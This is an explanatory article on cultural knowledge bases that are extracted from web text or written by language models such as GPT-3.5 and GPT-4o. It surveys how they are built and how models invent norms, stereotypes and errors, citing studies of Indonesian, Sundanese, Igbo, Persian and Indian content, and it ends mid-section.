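# Cultural knowledge bases written by language models: stereotypes, invented norms and checking by native speakers

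## What is a cultural knowledge base written by a language model, and how is one made?

A cultural knowledge base is a stored collection of statements about what people in named cultures do, believe or expect. A typical statement has three parts: "tipping", "Japan" and "Not a common practice". Researchers build these collections for chatbots and other software that serves people with different customs. A travel assistant can use the tipping entry to advise a visitor to Tokyo not to tip. In early projects, human contributors entered the statements, while later projects extracted them from web pages and social media. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, to write the statements. This method is cheap and produces very large collections, but it also produces stereotypes and invented norms. A stereotype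 is a generalised belief about a category of people that is applied to its members regardless of how they differ. An invented norm is an entry describing a custom, object or rule that the named group does not have.

The tipping entry comes from Mango, a knowledge base that Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum built with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024), their paper on Mango, defines an entry, or assertion, as a triple (c; g; s). Here the concept c is tipping, the cultural group g is Japan, and the statement s expresses in ordinary language what the group believes, expects or commonly does about the concept. The group can be a country, a religion, a region, or something as narrow as teenage girls in Korea. The triple has no place for the share of people who follow the practice, for exceptions, or for who reported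 it. If some restaurants in Japan do accept tips, the entry can include that fact only as a hedge in the wording of s.

### Statements taken from existing text

Before Mango, the main way to fill a cultural knowledge base automatically was to extract statements people had already written. Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022), in *StereoKG*, searched Reddit and Twitter for sentences that fit templates such as "Why are ..." or "... are so", with a nationality or a religious group in the gap. They assumed that such questions reveal what the askers believe about the group. From 11,259 sentences they derived 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious outlooks, including atheism. They saw no clear boundary between cultural knowledge and stereotypes, so they used the two terms interchangeably. Entries in StereoKG are therefore decent evidence of what people online say about a group,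 but poor evidence of what its members do.

*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes Candle, a system that searches much more broadly. It uses C4, a cleaned copy of a large web crawl with 365 million English articles, each stored with its web address. Candle picks out sentences that mention one of 386 subjects (countries, regions, religions, occupations), drops personal anecdotes, and sorts the rest by facets of culture such as food or clothing. The anecdote filter keeps "Germans like their currywurst" but removes a sentence about the writer's own trip to Germany. Candle produces 1.1 million sentences, grouped into 60,000 clusters of similar meaning.

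Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started from Wikipedia to build CultureAtlas, the resource presented in *No Culture Left Behind*. For every country, they downloaded pages on topics such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage, then followed links up to two steps from those pages. They chose Wikipedia because its editors argue over disputed passages until they reach common ground. CultureAtlas contains about 127,000 sentences that a language model classed as general social or cultural norms, out of 907,000 that the pipeline processed.

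Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) instead built *CultureBank* from people's own accounts. They collected comments on TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and later did the same on Reddit, for about 23,000 entries in all. They objected to the assertive tone of earlier resources, which present a practice as simply true of a group. Each CultureBank entry has eleven fields, including the setting, the person who acts and the person on the receiving end. Another field gives the level of agreement, from 0 to 1, averaged over at least five comments about the same behaviour. An entry can therefore record that some South Africans complain about having to work out prices and taxes separately while others do not, which would be hard to express in a Mango triple.

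These pipelines also use language models. GPT-3 wrote the one-sentence summaries of Candle's clusters, and Meta's Llama 2 extracted the eleven fields from the TikTok comments. A model can garble a source while summarising it, but a researcher who doubts an entry can in principle go back to the original sentence, read its context, check who published it, and, if the website is bad, remove everything else taken from it.

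An entry that a model generates has no source sentence to check it against. In the Candle paper, Nguyen and colleagues called knowledge bases from language models "inherently problematic" because nobody can trace an error to a particular source or filter out the document it came from. Two years later, three of the same four researchers built Mango by prompting a model, and they list the loss of traceability among its limitations. They add that OpenAI has not documented GPT-3.5's training text, so nobody can tell which cultures it systematically misses, and that a commercial service may change or disappear, so nobody can guarantee that the experiment can be repeated.

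Nguyen and colleagues accepted this trade-off to cover more concepts and cultural groups. Candle, then by far the largest resource of its kind with 60,000 clusters, still left out most of both. They reasoned that prompting a model draws indirectly on the text it learned from, which is similar in scale to a web crawl but has already had some of the spam and offensive material removed. They also suggest searching the web afterwards for a source. Finding a page that agrees with an entry is useful, but it does not establish where the model got the entry.

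In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) accepted the same trade-off when they extracted the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CCKG) from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table compares it with the others.

| Resource | Built by | Origin of the statements | Size | What stands behind an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | Deshpande and colleagues | Reddit and Twitter | 4,722 entries on 10 groups | Users' questions and remarks |
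| Candle | Nguyen and colleagues | C4 web crawl | 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters | Web pages with addresses |
| CultureAtlas | Fung and colleagues | Wikipedia and linked pages | About 127,000 sentences | Encyclopedia pages |
| CultureBank | Shi and colleagues | TikTok and Reddit | About 23,000 entries | At least five comments |
| Mango | Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 167,396 entries | The model's output, with a count of repeats |
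| CCKG | Tonga and colleagues | GPT-4o | 54,072 entries in five languages | The model's output |

### Mango: prompting for contrasts

The simplest way to get cultural statements out of a model is to ask for a list. For the Candle paper, Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for 20 short sentences at a time about notable food, clothing or traditions in a given country. Much of the output was true of nearly everyone. For clothing in China, the model wrote that people wear coats and scarves in winter and that shoes are important. Human raters found GPT-3's sentences about as plausible as Candle's but much less distinctive.

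The examples in Mango's prompts steer the model towards differences between cultures, although no instruction mentions contrast. Each prompt contains five examples, drawn at random from ten that people wrote by hand, and each example gives one concept with two views of it from different cultures. The example for "car", for instance, pairs "Important in US, Germany" with "Considered luxury item in poorer countries". A request for assertions about a new concept, such as chopsticks, follows the examples. For chopsticks, the model returned "Standard eating utensils" for Japan and "Considered exotic and less commonly used for everyday meals" for Western countries.

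A second type of prompt specifies a culture and leaves the concept to the model. For example, it asks for assertions in which one of the cultures is Japan. This type of prompt produced the tipping entry and its other half, which describes tipping in the USA as common and expected in the service industry.

Nguyen and colleagues gave the model one half of each concept-culture pair and had it fill in the other. They decided against asking about every concept in every culture because there were too many combinations, many of them senseless. The 31,196 concepts and 10,796 cultures they ended up using would have made some 337 million pairs. Having the model fill in the other half avoids most of that work, but it also means that the model's output, rather than a researcher's judgment, determines which customs are recorded for which group.

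The researchers started with 19,940 seed concepts from Candle and from ConceptNet, an older commonsense collection compiled by hand. They had only 286 seed cultures, made up of 272 places and 14 religions. Because the concept prompts let the model name any culture, the first round produced 10,510 new culture names. The researchers fed these names into the culture prompts, which produced 11,256 new concepts, and then fed those into the concept prompts. The model had therefore supplied more than 97 per cent of the culture names used in the prompts. To get varied answers, the researchers ran every prompt five times with the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, set to 1.0.

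These runs gave 581,563 distinct assertions. Simple filters then removed statements shorter than two words or longer than 25, statements of more than one sentence, and cultures with vague names such as "Other cultures" or "Some parts of Asia". The list of forbidden words used to catch vague names includes "and", so the rule, taken literally, would also remove Trinidad and Tobago. The filters, none of which tests whether a statement is true, left 507,780 assertions.

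Many of the remaining assertions repeat one another in different words, since the model writes about "tipping", "leaving tip" and "tipping service staff", and about "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture". To group them, Nguyen and colleagues turned each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the embeddings. Half a million assertions were too many to cluster at once, so the team first clustered the concepts into 4,571 groups and the cultures into 1,610, and then compared only assertions that shared both a concept group and a culture group. This produced 167,396 clusters of assertions, the largest with 141 members.

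GPT-3.5 then wrote one full sentence summarizing each cluster, and these sentences are the entries of the finished knowledge base. In the cluster about tipping in Japan, the most frequent member is "Not a common practice", and three longer variants add that tipping may come across as rude. GPT-3.5 combined them into a sentence stating that tipping is not common in Japan and "can be considered rude or impolite". The sentence is listed with a frequency of nine, the total for all four members, although the variants that mention rudeness account for only four. A reader would naturally take the nine to apply to both claims.

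Mango also ranks its entries by frequency. Nguyen and colleagues treat a high count as a sign that an entry is significant, and crowd workers rated the 60,000 most frequent entries slightly above the full set. In Candle, a cluster's size reflects how many web sentences make a similar point, and in CultureBank it reflects how many comments do. But in Mango it reflects how often one model produced a similar sentence when researchers prompted it repeatedly. A belief that is common in the training text will score high whether or not it is accurate, and so might a phrase that the model favours.

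The finished collection covers some cultures far more than others. The United States has 9,097 entries, Japan 4,597 and India 3,670. "Western countries", treated as a single culture, has 5,788, more than any actual country except the United States. Māori culture has 73, and the average across some 11,000 cultures is about 15. The most common concepts are family, tea and hospitality.

All of this took less than five hours in January 2024. OpenAI's fees were $71 for the assertions and $41 for the summary sentences, for a total of $112, or about 15 entries for a cent. By contrast, preparing the web text alone for Candle had taken two days on a cluster of 6,000 processor cores.

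### CCKG: chains of actions

Tonga and colleagues object that resources such as Mango reduce culture to isolated facts, when many customs are sequences. An Indonesian wedding, for example, has a series of steps from the proposal to the marriage, and separate statements about proposals, dowries and clothes don't record the order. Junior Tonga, the lead author, explains the idea behind the project in *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university with which three of the four researchers are affiliated. People who see one event infer what came before it, what will probably follow and how others will feel. A model trained on text from many societies may have learned the same inferences, and prompting might extract them.

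Each entry in CCKG is an if-then triple made up of a first action, a relation, and a second action. Three of the five relations come from ATOMIC, an earlier collection of everyday cause and effect with little coverage of culture. Tonga and colleagues added the other two, xNext and oNext. In the relation names, x stands for the person who acts and o for other people.

| Relation | What it links | Example |
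|---|---|---|
| xNext | An action and what x will probably want to do afterwards | buys groceries → wants to cook |
| xEffect | An action and its effect on x | gives a gift → gets thanked |
| xNeed | An action and what x must do first | cooks a meal → gathers ingredients |
| oNext | An action and what others will probably want to do afterwards | calls the police → they dispatch officers |
| oEffect | An action and its effect on others | insults someone → they feel angry |

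Each graph covers one country, so this triple has no slot for a culture, unlike a Mango triple. China, Indonesia, Japan and Egypt each have one graph in English and one in the national language, and England has one, for a total of nine. Tonga and colleagues used prompts covering 65 subtopics under 11 topics of daily life, from breakfast and greetings to inheritance and traditional medicine. They adapted the topic list from *IndoCulture* (2024), a test of cultural reasoning that local people in eleven Indonesian provinces wrote by hand.

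Construction begins with a prompt that names a country and a subtopic and requests "as many if-then cultural commonsense knowledge statements as possible". For breakfast in Indonesia, Tonga and colleagues show three of the resulting assertions:

- If someone looks for breakfast, they will next want to find soto ayam, a spiced chicken soup.
- If someone looks for breakfast, they will next want to order it from a warung, a small street-side eatery.
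- If someone finds soto ayam, the effect is that they feel the warmth and comfort of a soupy, flavourful dish.

The next stage expands only the xNext and oNext links, in two ways. The first adds steps between two linked actions. Between looking for breakfast and finding soto ayam, GPT-4o inserted having a breakfast of lontong (compressed rice) and then choosing a traditional side dish. The second adds steps that could follow the last action. In GPT-4o's output, a person who has found soto ayam might then order breakfast from a warung or ask for a side of sambal, a chilli paste.

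Ordering from a warung was already in the knowledge base, so the merging rule applies. The program computes a similarity score between each newly proposed action and every existing one. If the highest score is above 0.8, the program uses the existing action in place of the new one; otherwise it adds the new action to the graph. Merging keeps the graph from filling up with rewordings and connects separate chains of actions, so several paths can lead to ordering from the same warung. With such a threshold, the program may also merge two actions that differ by one important word, such as the name of a dish.

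The program keeps at most six continuations per action for the next round and runs three rounds. It then strings assertions together into paths, in which the second action of one assertion is the first action of the next. The breakfast example yields this one, in shortened wording:

want breakfast → eat lontong → pick a side dish → get soto ayam → order at a warung

Every food and place in this path is Indonesian, and most of the links make sense by themselves, but the sequence is odd because the person eats first and orders last. A path can be incoherent even when its parts are acceptable, so Tonga and colleagues had native speakers rate the coherence of paths separately from the correctness and cultural relevance of single assertions.

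After duplicates and malformed items were removed, the English graphs had 37,363 assertions and the national-language graphs had 16,709. The gap in paths was wider, at 27,649 to 6,571. The English graph for Japan has 7,565 assertions and 7,581 paths with an average length of about 18, so each assertion appears in about 18 paths on average. In the Japanese-language graph, paths average only about four assertions, and each assertion appears in fewer than two paths on average. A false assertion therefore affects many more paths in the English graph.

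### Three uses as ground truth

Tonga and colleagues describe CCKG as a research prototype that should not be regarded as a formal dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues advise against using Mango in live products without carefully considering the risks. Researchers still use such entries as ground truth, meaning they assume the entries are correct when they prompt, train or score another system.

A date of birth can be checked against a register, but whether tipping is uncommon in Japan depends on what many people there do and expect of one another, which varies with person, place and decade and isn't fixed by any single document. Nguyen and colleagues remark in the Candle paper that the precision of commonsense knowledge is usually not a yes-or-no matter. Shi and colleagues did not try to fact-check CultureBank, and their annotators judged only whether related information existed online.

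The first use puts entries into a model's prompt. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an American named John has dinner with his friend Kenji in Tokyo and wants to leave 10,000 yen for a bill of 8,000. Given only the scene, GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank John for a generous tip. The researchers' program then searched Mango for up to two entries closest in meaning to the scene and added the one about tipping to the prompt. With that entry in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had Kenji tell John that 8,000 yen was enough. The search measures similarity of wording and topic, and no step before the reply checks whether the entry is correct. CCKG is used the same way: five assertions or one path go into the prompt of a smaller model before it answers a question about Indonesia or the Arab world, or writes a story.

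A second use is to train another model on the entries, or on texts that a model generates from them. Deshpande and colleagues turned StereoKG into plain sentences and trained a language model further on them, hoping to improve its detection of hate speech. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 9,402 CultureBank entries. More recent projects let a model write the training material. *C-Mining* (2026) describes a set of 50,000 synthetic instruction-response pairs, generated from culture-specific terms that a program had picked out. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) covers a method in which a GPT model retrieves and writes up cultural information, which the researchers use to train a separate add-on for each culture. According to that paper, the trustworthiness of the retrieved content is "guaranteed by the alignment of the adopted GPT model". But alignment, which trains a model to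 be helpful and inoffensive, does not check what the model reports about, for example, weddings in a particular country.

Stored norms can also shape training indirectly. *CRISP* (2026) used 1,629 norms from three existing cultural test sets to build a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers. Two of those sets contained only questions and their correct answers, so a DeepSeek model inferred the norm behind each one. Training is harder to undo than prompting, because a developer can quickly delete a bad entry from a database, but a trained model's weights contain no separate entry to delete.

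The third use is as an answer key. Developers need questions with known answers to test how much their models understand about different cultures. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, observe that language models increasingly generate data for evaluation as well as for training. CultureAtlas is a true-or-false test of this type, in which sentences from Wikipedia count as true. For the false ones, Fung and colleagues prompted a model to take a real norm and "come up with norms that are not true" on the same topic. They used GPT-4 to discard absurd results and a web search to discard any that a real page supported. One of the remaining sentences describes a Bhutanese tradition of wearing "Khyenkhor Robes", whose threads carry the blessings of Buddhist monks. The researchers' checks found no evidence of such a tradition, but the sentence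 is plausible enough to appear in a guidebook.

Other tests build longer questions from cultural entries. *mSCoRe* (2025) develops CultureBank entries into reasoning problems of increasing difficulty. *CultureLens*, a test of 9,261 items introduced in *The Culture Within* (2026), starts from the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas, a public website about social customs that is unrelated to CultureAtlas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracts single norms from the profiles of 75 countries, then writes a situation for each norm and two possible responses, one that fits the norm and one that contradicts it. *The Culture Within* treats the norms as preferences because people within a country vary so much, but each item still has one response that counts as supported.

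Tests also differ in how easy it is to trace a suspicious answer. *CultureForest* (2026) draws on the same expert-verified Cultural Atlas profiles and links every question to the specific norms it relies on, so a critic can look them up. *IndoCulture* was developed by people who live in the provinces it covers. When a model writes an answer key from memory, there are no source norms or local contributors to consult.

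## How does a model come to record customs that do not exist?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a word or part of a word that is likely to follow the text so far. The resulting sentences tend to resemble those in its training text. The model does not look up the custom in this process, so a false statement about a wedding can read as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Some invented norms are entirely false, while others describe a real ritual or dish but get one detail wrong.

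### Four kinds of invented norm

The simplest kind of error is describing a thing that does not exist. Putri and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo adapt English quiz questions to local cultures. In Indonesian, it replaced the bald eagle with the Javan hawk-eagle, a real bird. In Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia with 34 million speakers, it produced "garuda puspa", which literally means "eagle flower" and does not exist.

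In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied how language models portray Indian cultures in stories. They first showed stories by GPT-4 to nine people in three focus groups and to 15 others individually. Each person read at least three stories set in a region they knew and marked whatever seemed wrong. In one story, a character visits a market called "Guntur Uppala Kambam" in the city of Guntur. A reader pointed out that no such market exists.

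A model can also assign a real ritual to the wrong group. One wedding story included Kashi Yatra, in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life, and a reader objected that this was not a ritual in their culture. Kashi Yatra exists elsewhere in India, so a web search for the name would seem to confirm the entry. Sometimes the model has the right group but assigns the custom to the wrong person. In another story, a guest wore a Mundavalya, a piece of Maharashtrian wedding jewellery that only the bride and groom wear.

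In other cases the group is right but the setting is wrong. One story described khakhra, a Gujarati snack that people usually eat ready-made, as a freshly cooked breakfast. Another placed chicken tikka stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where selling meat would violate religious custom. A visitor who relied on the second story could cause offence.

Finally, a model can present a rare or past practice as general. A story set in Kathmandu described a local economy that thrives on barter, with apples traded for grain, and a reader asked whether it was set in the Middle Ages. A claim like this can start as an accurate account of an earlier period and become false once the date is lost. A Mango triple has no field for the date, only for a concept, a group and a statement.

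Bhagat and colleagues note that one participant may accept what another calls inaccurate. People have little room to disagree about whether a market exists, but much more about how many people must follow a practice before it counts as a custom.

### Little text in the language

A common explanation for invented norms is that the model saw too little text in the language. An experiment in Sundanese is relevant, but its numbers need care. Putri and colleagues started from CommonsenseQA, a set of about 12,000 English multiple-choice questions on everyday life, and selected some 2,000 that did not suit Indonesia because they mentioned things like snow or American names. When GPT-4 Turbo adapted English questions directly into Sundanese in a trial run, about 90% of the samples contained errors, and half of the errors were hallucinations like "garuda puspa". Errors were less frequent in Indonesian,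 so the researchers used Google Translate to translate the Indonesian versions into Sundanese instead.

They then checked the 158 questions in the test set, counting a concept as correct if it was real and relevant to the local context. In Indonesian 95.57% of the concepts passed, and in Sundanese 77.22%. The drop comes from Google Translate's errors rather than gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of Sundanese life. The errors included "house lizard" for a house gecko and a dental clinic with the English word "dental" left in. Geckos and dental clinics exist in West Java, but the translation used the wrong words for them. The Indonesian score is also less impressive than it looks, because 119 of the 158 concepts, such as "tower" and "grape", needed little more than translation.

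For a separate dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions directly in each language, using categories and concepts that the researchers prepared. The researchers reviewed 300 random samples and sorted the errors by type.

| Result | Questions, Indonesian | Questions, Sundanese | Answer options, Indonesian | Answer options, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 68.67% | 51.00% | 93.00% | 58.67% |
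| Wrong language | 0% | 6.67% | 0% | 31.67% |
| Poor fluency | 11.33% | 18.00% | 0.67% | 1.33% |
| Typos and mechanics | 17.00% | 16.33% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Context | 3.00% | 8.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid options | not applicable | not applicable | 5.67% | 8.33% |

Only the errors in the last two rows are close to false content. An "invalid options" error usually means that none of the answers offered is correct. Both rows are somewhat worse in Sundanese, but most of the gap in the answer options comes from Indonesian words appearing in Sundanese text. An invented custom described in perfect Sundanese is harder to catch than a stray Indonesian word, which a fluent speaker will notice immediately.

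The quality of a model's language and the accuracy of its content also varied separately in a study of Igbo, which roughly 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 59 open questions about matters such as kinship, food and proverbs to eight models, in English and in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist scored accuracy and language quality separately, each from 0 to 2. When the questions switched to Igbo, accuracy did not change significantly for six of the eight models, while language quality fell significantly for five. The linguist labelled 93% of the answers to the English questions as primarily hallucinations, so most of the false content was present even when the models were questioned in English.

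This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one person did all the scoring and several of the models averaged only about 0.1 out of 2 for accuracy, so their scores had almost no room to fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model with a much higher score, improved from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the prompt was entirely in Igbo.

Broader measurements of hallucination by language disagree with one another. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, compared generated biographies in 19 languages with Wikipedia and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with much text and languages with little. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, covered 30 languages and 11 open models, with more than 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles. They trained a detector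 to mark false words in the answers and corrected the count for the detector's own mistakes:

estimated rate = (precision × words flagged) ÷ (recall × total words)

Precision is the share of flagged words that are false, and recall is the share of false words that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 words out of 10,000, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5. About 800 of the flagged words are false, and these are half of all the false words, so the estimate is 1,600 false words, or 16% of the text.

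The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%, and a language's rate did not correlate with how much text it has. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%. Since the two studies disagree, the claim that less text means more hallucination is unproven. Both studies also test topics that have a Wikipedia article, and many local customs don't.

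The amount of text about a culture may matter more than the amount in its language. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, asked models questions whose answers differ by country, such as the usual colour of a wedding dress. In English, GPT-4 scored between 81% and 85% for the United States, China and India, but 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Models usually did worse in the local language. GPT-4 fell to 45% for Kenya in Swahili, though it rose to 51% for Iran in Farsi. In a second task, naming the country that a statement from Candle described, GPT-4 did better in Farsi and Swahili than in English. These models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment shows why language and culture need separate tests.

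### Borrowed items and default items

Researchers need a model's training text to find out where a cultural answer came from. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", with 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing.

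For each food or garment in the completions, the researchers counted the training documents that mention it near a culture's name and are mainly about that culture. They divided this count by the number of all training documents that mention the item. They classed an item, such as miso soup, as memorised for a culture if the result for that culture was far higher than for the others.

OLMo-7B had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, with an average of about 11. It had memorised at least one item of clothing for only 45 cultures, with an average of about two. Cultures that appear in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly).

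When the model had nothing specific to draw on, it often gave a generic answer. Items such as chicken, rice and jeans, which it gave for at least half of all cultures, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Memorised items made up about 4% of the food responses and 0.8% of the clothing responses. The generic items are extremely common in the training text, where almost all the generic garments appear at least 1,000 times more often than the memorised ones.

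The model also borrowed from better-documented cultures. It had memorised the kimono as Japanese clothing but also gave it as an answer for South Korea. Documents that mention the kimono and both countries tend to be about Asian fashion, art and traditional clothing, and Li and colleagues suggest that these shared contexts lead the model to associate the kimono with South Korea too. Such borrowing accounted for an average of 11% of the food responses and 4% of the clothing responses. For food, it was more common among cultures with fewer documents.

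The method counts words and does not check facts, so these percentages are not error rates. It tied biryani to India and the hijab to Iran, so it classed them as borrowed when the model placed them in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where both are ordinary. The researchers also didn't retrain the model with more text about a neglected culture, so the link between scarce text and borrowing is a correlation. It is still the most direct evidence available of how a model assigns a real garment to the wrong people.

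A model can fall back on one famous item even within a single country. When GPT-4 Turbo adapted English concepts to Indonesia, it used the komodo dragon far more than any other replacement, including for the beaver. Putri and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain too little about Indonesia, or that the English concept may have no direct Indonesian equivalent. More text would help only with the first problem, because Indonesia has no native beavers for it to describe.

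The komodo dragon is real and lives in Indonesia, so it would pass a check of the concept alone. But if a model took a statement about beavers building dams and changed only the animal, it would produce the false claim that komodo dragons build dams. The same could happen if a model replaced an unfamiliar wedding dish with a famous one from the same country.

### Prompts that require an answer

The Candle paper prompted GPT-3 for 20 sentences about clothing in a country. Such a prompt fixes the number of customs before anyone knows how many the model can describe accurately. CCKG's prompt requests as many statements as possible. Nothing in either prompt makes the model stop when it runs out of well-documented customs.

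*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested what models do when they have to give an answer, using Persian idioms and proverbs. It gave six models 200 meanings and instructed them to reply to each with one Persian expression and nothing else. Native speakers then sorted the answers into correct expressions, real expressions with the wrong meaning, and expressions that do not exist. For example, a correct Persian idiom for a person who feels superior to others is "a special thread spun separately". One model produced "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom.

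GPT-4.1 gave a correct expression for 60.5% of the meanings, a real but wrong one for 19%, and a non-existent one for 20.5%. Across the six models and two wordings of the meanings, the share of non-existent expressions ranged from 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 69.5% for Qwen3-235B. When the models had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom, the share ranged from 25% to 94%, although these figures include word-for-word translations.

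Some models that invented many idioms could also reject invented ones. When Hosseini and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B 200 fabricated expressions and asked whether each was real, it accepted only 4.5%. But when they asked whether each was fake, it wrongly treated 37% as genuine. All six models did better with the first question, for which the right answer was always "no", so a tendency to answer "no" may explain part of their success. The main experiment had no version in which a model could decline to answer, so its figures show how often models invent an idiom when the prompt requires one, but not how many of those inventions the requirement causes.

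A prompt can also assume a custom that doesn't exist. Uzor and colleagues criticise BLEnD, a 2024 test of everyday cultural knowledge, for including a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. Any dish a model names in reply is an invented norm. CCKG has a similar risk because its prompts use one list of subtopics, adapted from an Indonesian test, for all five countries. If a subtopic has no real counterpart in one of them, the model is still prompted for customs about it.

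### Errors despite the right knowledge

The later stages of TALES suggest that giving models more cultural knowledge would fix only part of the problem. Bhagat and colleagues derived seven categories of error from the comments of the first 24 readers.

| Category | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Khakhra is a freshly cooked breakfast |
| Unlikely scenario | Someone plays a dhol, a type of drum, at a school's morning assembly |
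| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" stands in for a particular dish |
| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji", a word for an uncle, is translated as "aunt" |
| Logical error | The priest of a temple is called Father Thomas |

Clichés and oversimplifications have more to do with stereotypes than with invention. Most invented norms in a knowledge base would fall under the categories for cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios and factual errors.

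The researchers then recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India. Each read five stories, 540 in total, set in a city, town or village they knew well. Six models had written the stories in English and 13 Indian languages, with a target length of about 1,000 words. The annotators marked 2,925 passages as misrepresentations, an average of 5.42 per story, or about one in every five sentences. 88% of the stories contained at least one.

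The 88% figure is a poor guide to how often a single statement is wrong. A long story has many chances for a mistake, a misspelling counts as much as an invented ritual, and only one person judged each story. A more useful figure for knowledge bases is the share of culturally specific items, such as dishes, clothes and social practices, that the stories misrepresented, which ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.4% for Aya 32B. A model can also avoid mistakes by being vague. Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest errors per story but also used the fewest specific items, about 46 per story compared with Gemini's 87.

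Errors per story were 56% higher in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English, and four times as high in the nine languages with less text. As in the Sundanese data, much of the increase came from language mistakes. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 and 0.4 in the two groups of Indian languages, which the researchers attribute to those stories containing fewer specific items.

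Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more error than stories set in cities of a million or more, and cultural and factual errors increased most. This fits the idea that models do worse on places people have written less about.

To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 questions, called TALES-QA. For instance, if an annotator had noted that a statue stood in the wrong place, the question would be where it stands. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked and corrected them. On average, the six models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in the Indian languages. They could also answer many questions based on their own mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly answered 75.7% of the English questions derived from errors in its own stories.

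So the models often had the correct information and still wrote something false. A direct question focuses the model on a statue's location, but in a story the location is one of hundreds of details, and the model has to get it right without a reminder.

Some of the correct answers may not reflect much knowledge, however. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model could get some right by guessing. Other studies find that models are much better at choosing an answer than at producing one. In the Igbo study, GPT-4o mini picked the right option for 87.0% of the questions but gave a fully correct explanation for only 2.3%. On 100 of Putri and colleagues' Indonesian questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from about 90% to 75% once the options were removed, mostly because its answers became too general. Even with help from the question format, the models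 in TALES missed nearly a quarter of the English questions and two-fifths of the others, so lack of knowledge remains a substantial cause.

The 88% figure and the 5.42 errors per story can't be applied to knowledge bases, because a knowledge-base entry is a general claim, usually made in a single short sentence. A storyteller may invent a market, and a sentence about one character's breakfast doesn't imply that everyone in Gujarat eats the same thing. The same kinds of mistake can still occur in entries, since a model can just as easily put khakhra in the wrong setting or Kashi Yatra in the wrong community. The gap between answering and writing probably exists for entries too, because a prompt for a list of customs, like a prompt for a story, leaves the model to choose the details.

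### How chains multiply errors

Errors add up when a knowledge base strings assertions together into paths, as CCKG does. Suppose each link in a path has a 0.9 probability of being right, and that the links are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more or less likely. The probability that all ten links in a path are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

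0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Although nine out of ten links are correct, about two-thirds of ten-link paths contain at least one error. For 90% of these paths to be entirely correct, about 99% of links would need to be correct.

Real links are unlikely to be independent, because GPT-4o wrote CCKG's later steps as continuations of earlier ones. If a path begins with a ritual that the group does not practise, the next steps will probably describe the same ritual. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer paths, so more than 35% of paths would be free of errors, but the others could be wrong from beginning to end.

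The graphs for Japan show how path length matters. Tonga and colleagues report that native speakers judged 88.3% of the assertions in the English-language graph correct, compared with 83.4% in the Japanese-language graph, but found only 42.9% of the English paths coherent, compared with 63.9% of the Japanese ones. If errors were independent, an English path of average length (about 18 assertions) would be entirely correct about 11% of the time, and a Japanese path of average length (about four) about 48% of the time.

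The ratings are higher than these predictions partly because coherence is an easier test than correctness. A path is coherent if its steps follow logically without contradiction, so even a path about an invented ceremony can pass. In the English graph for Egypt, the raters found 96.1% of the paths coherent but only 89.2% of the single assertions correct.

### Why repetition is weak evidence

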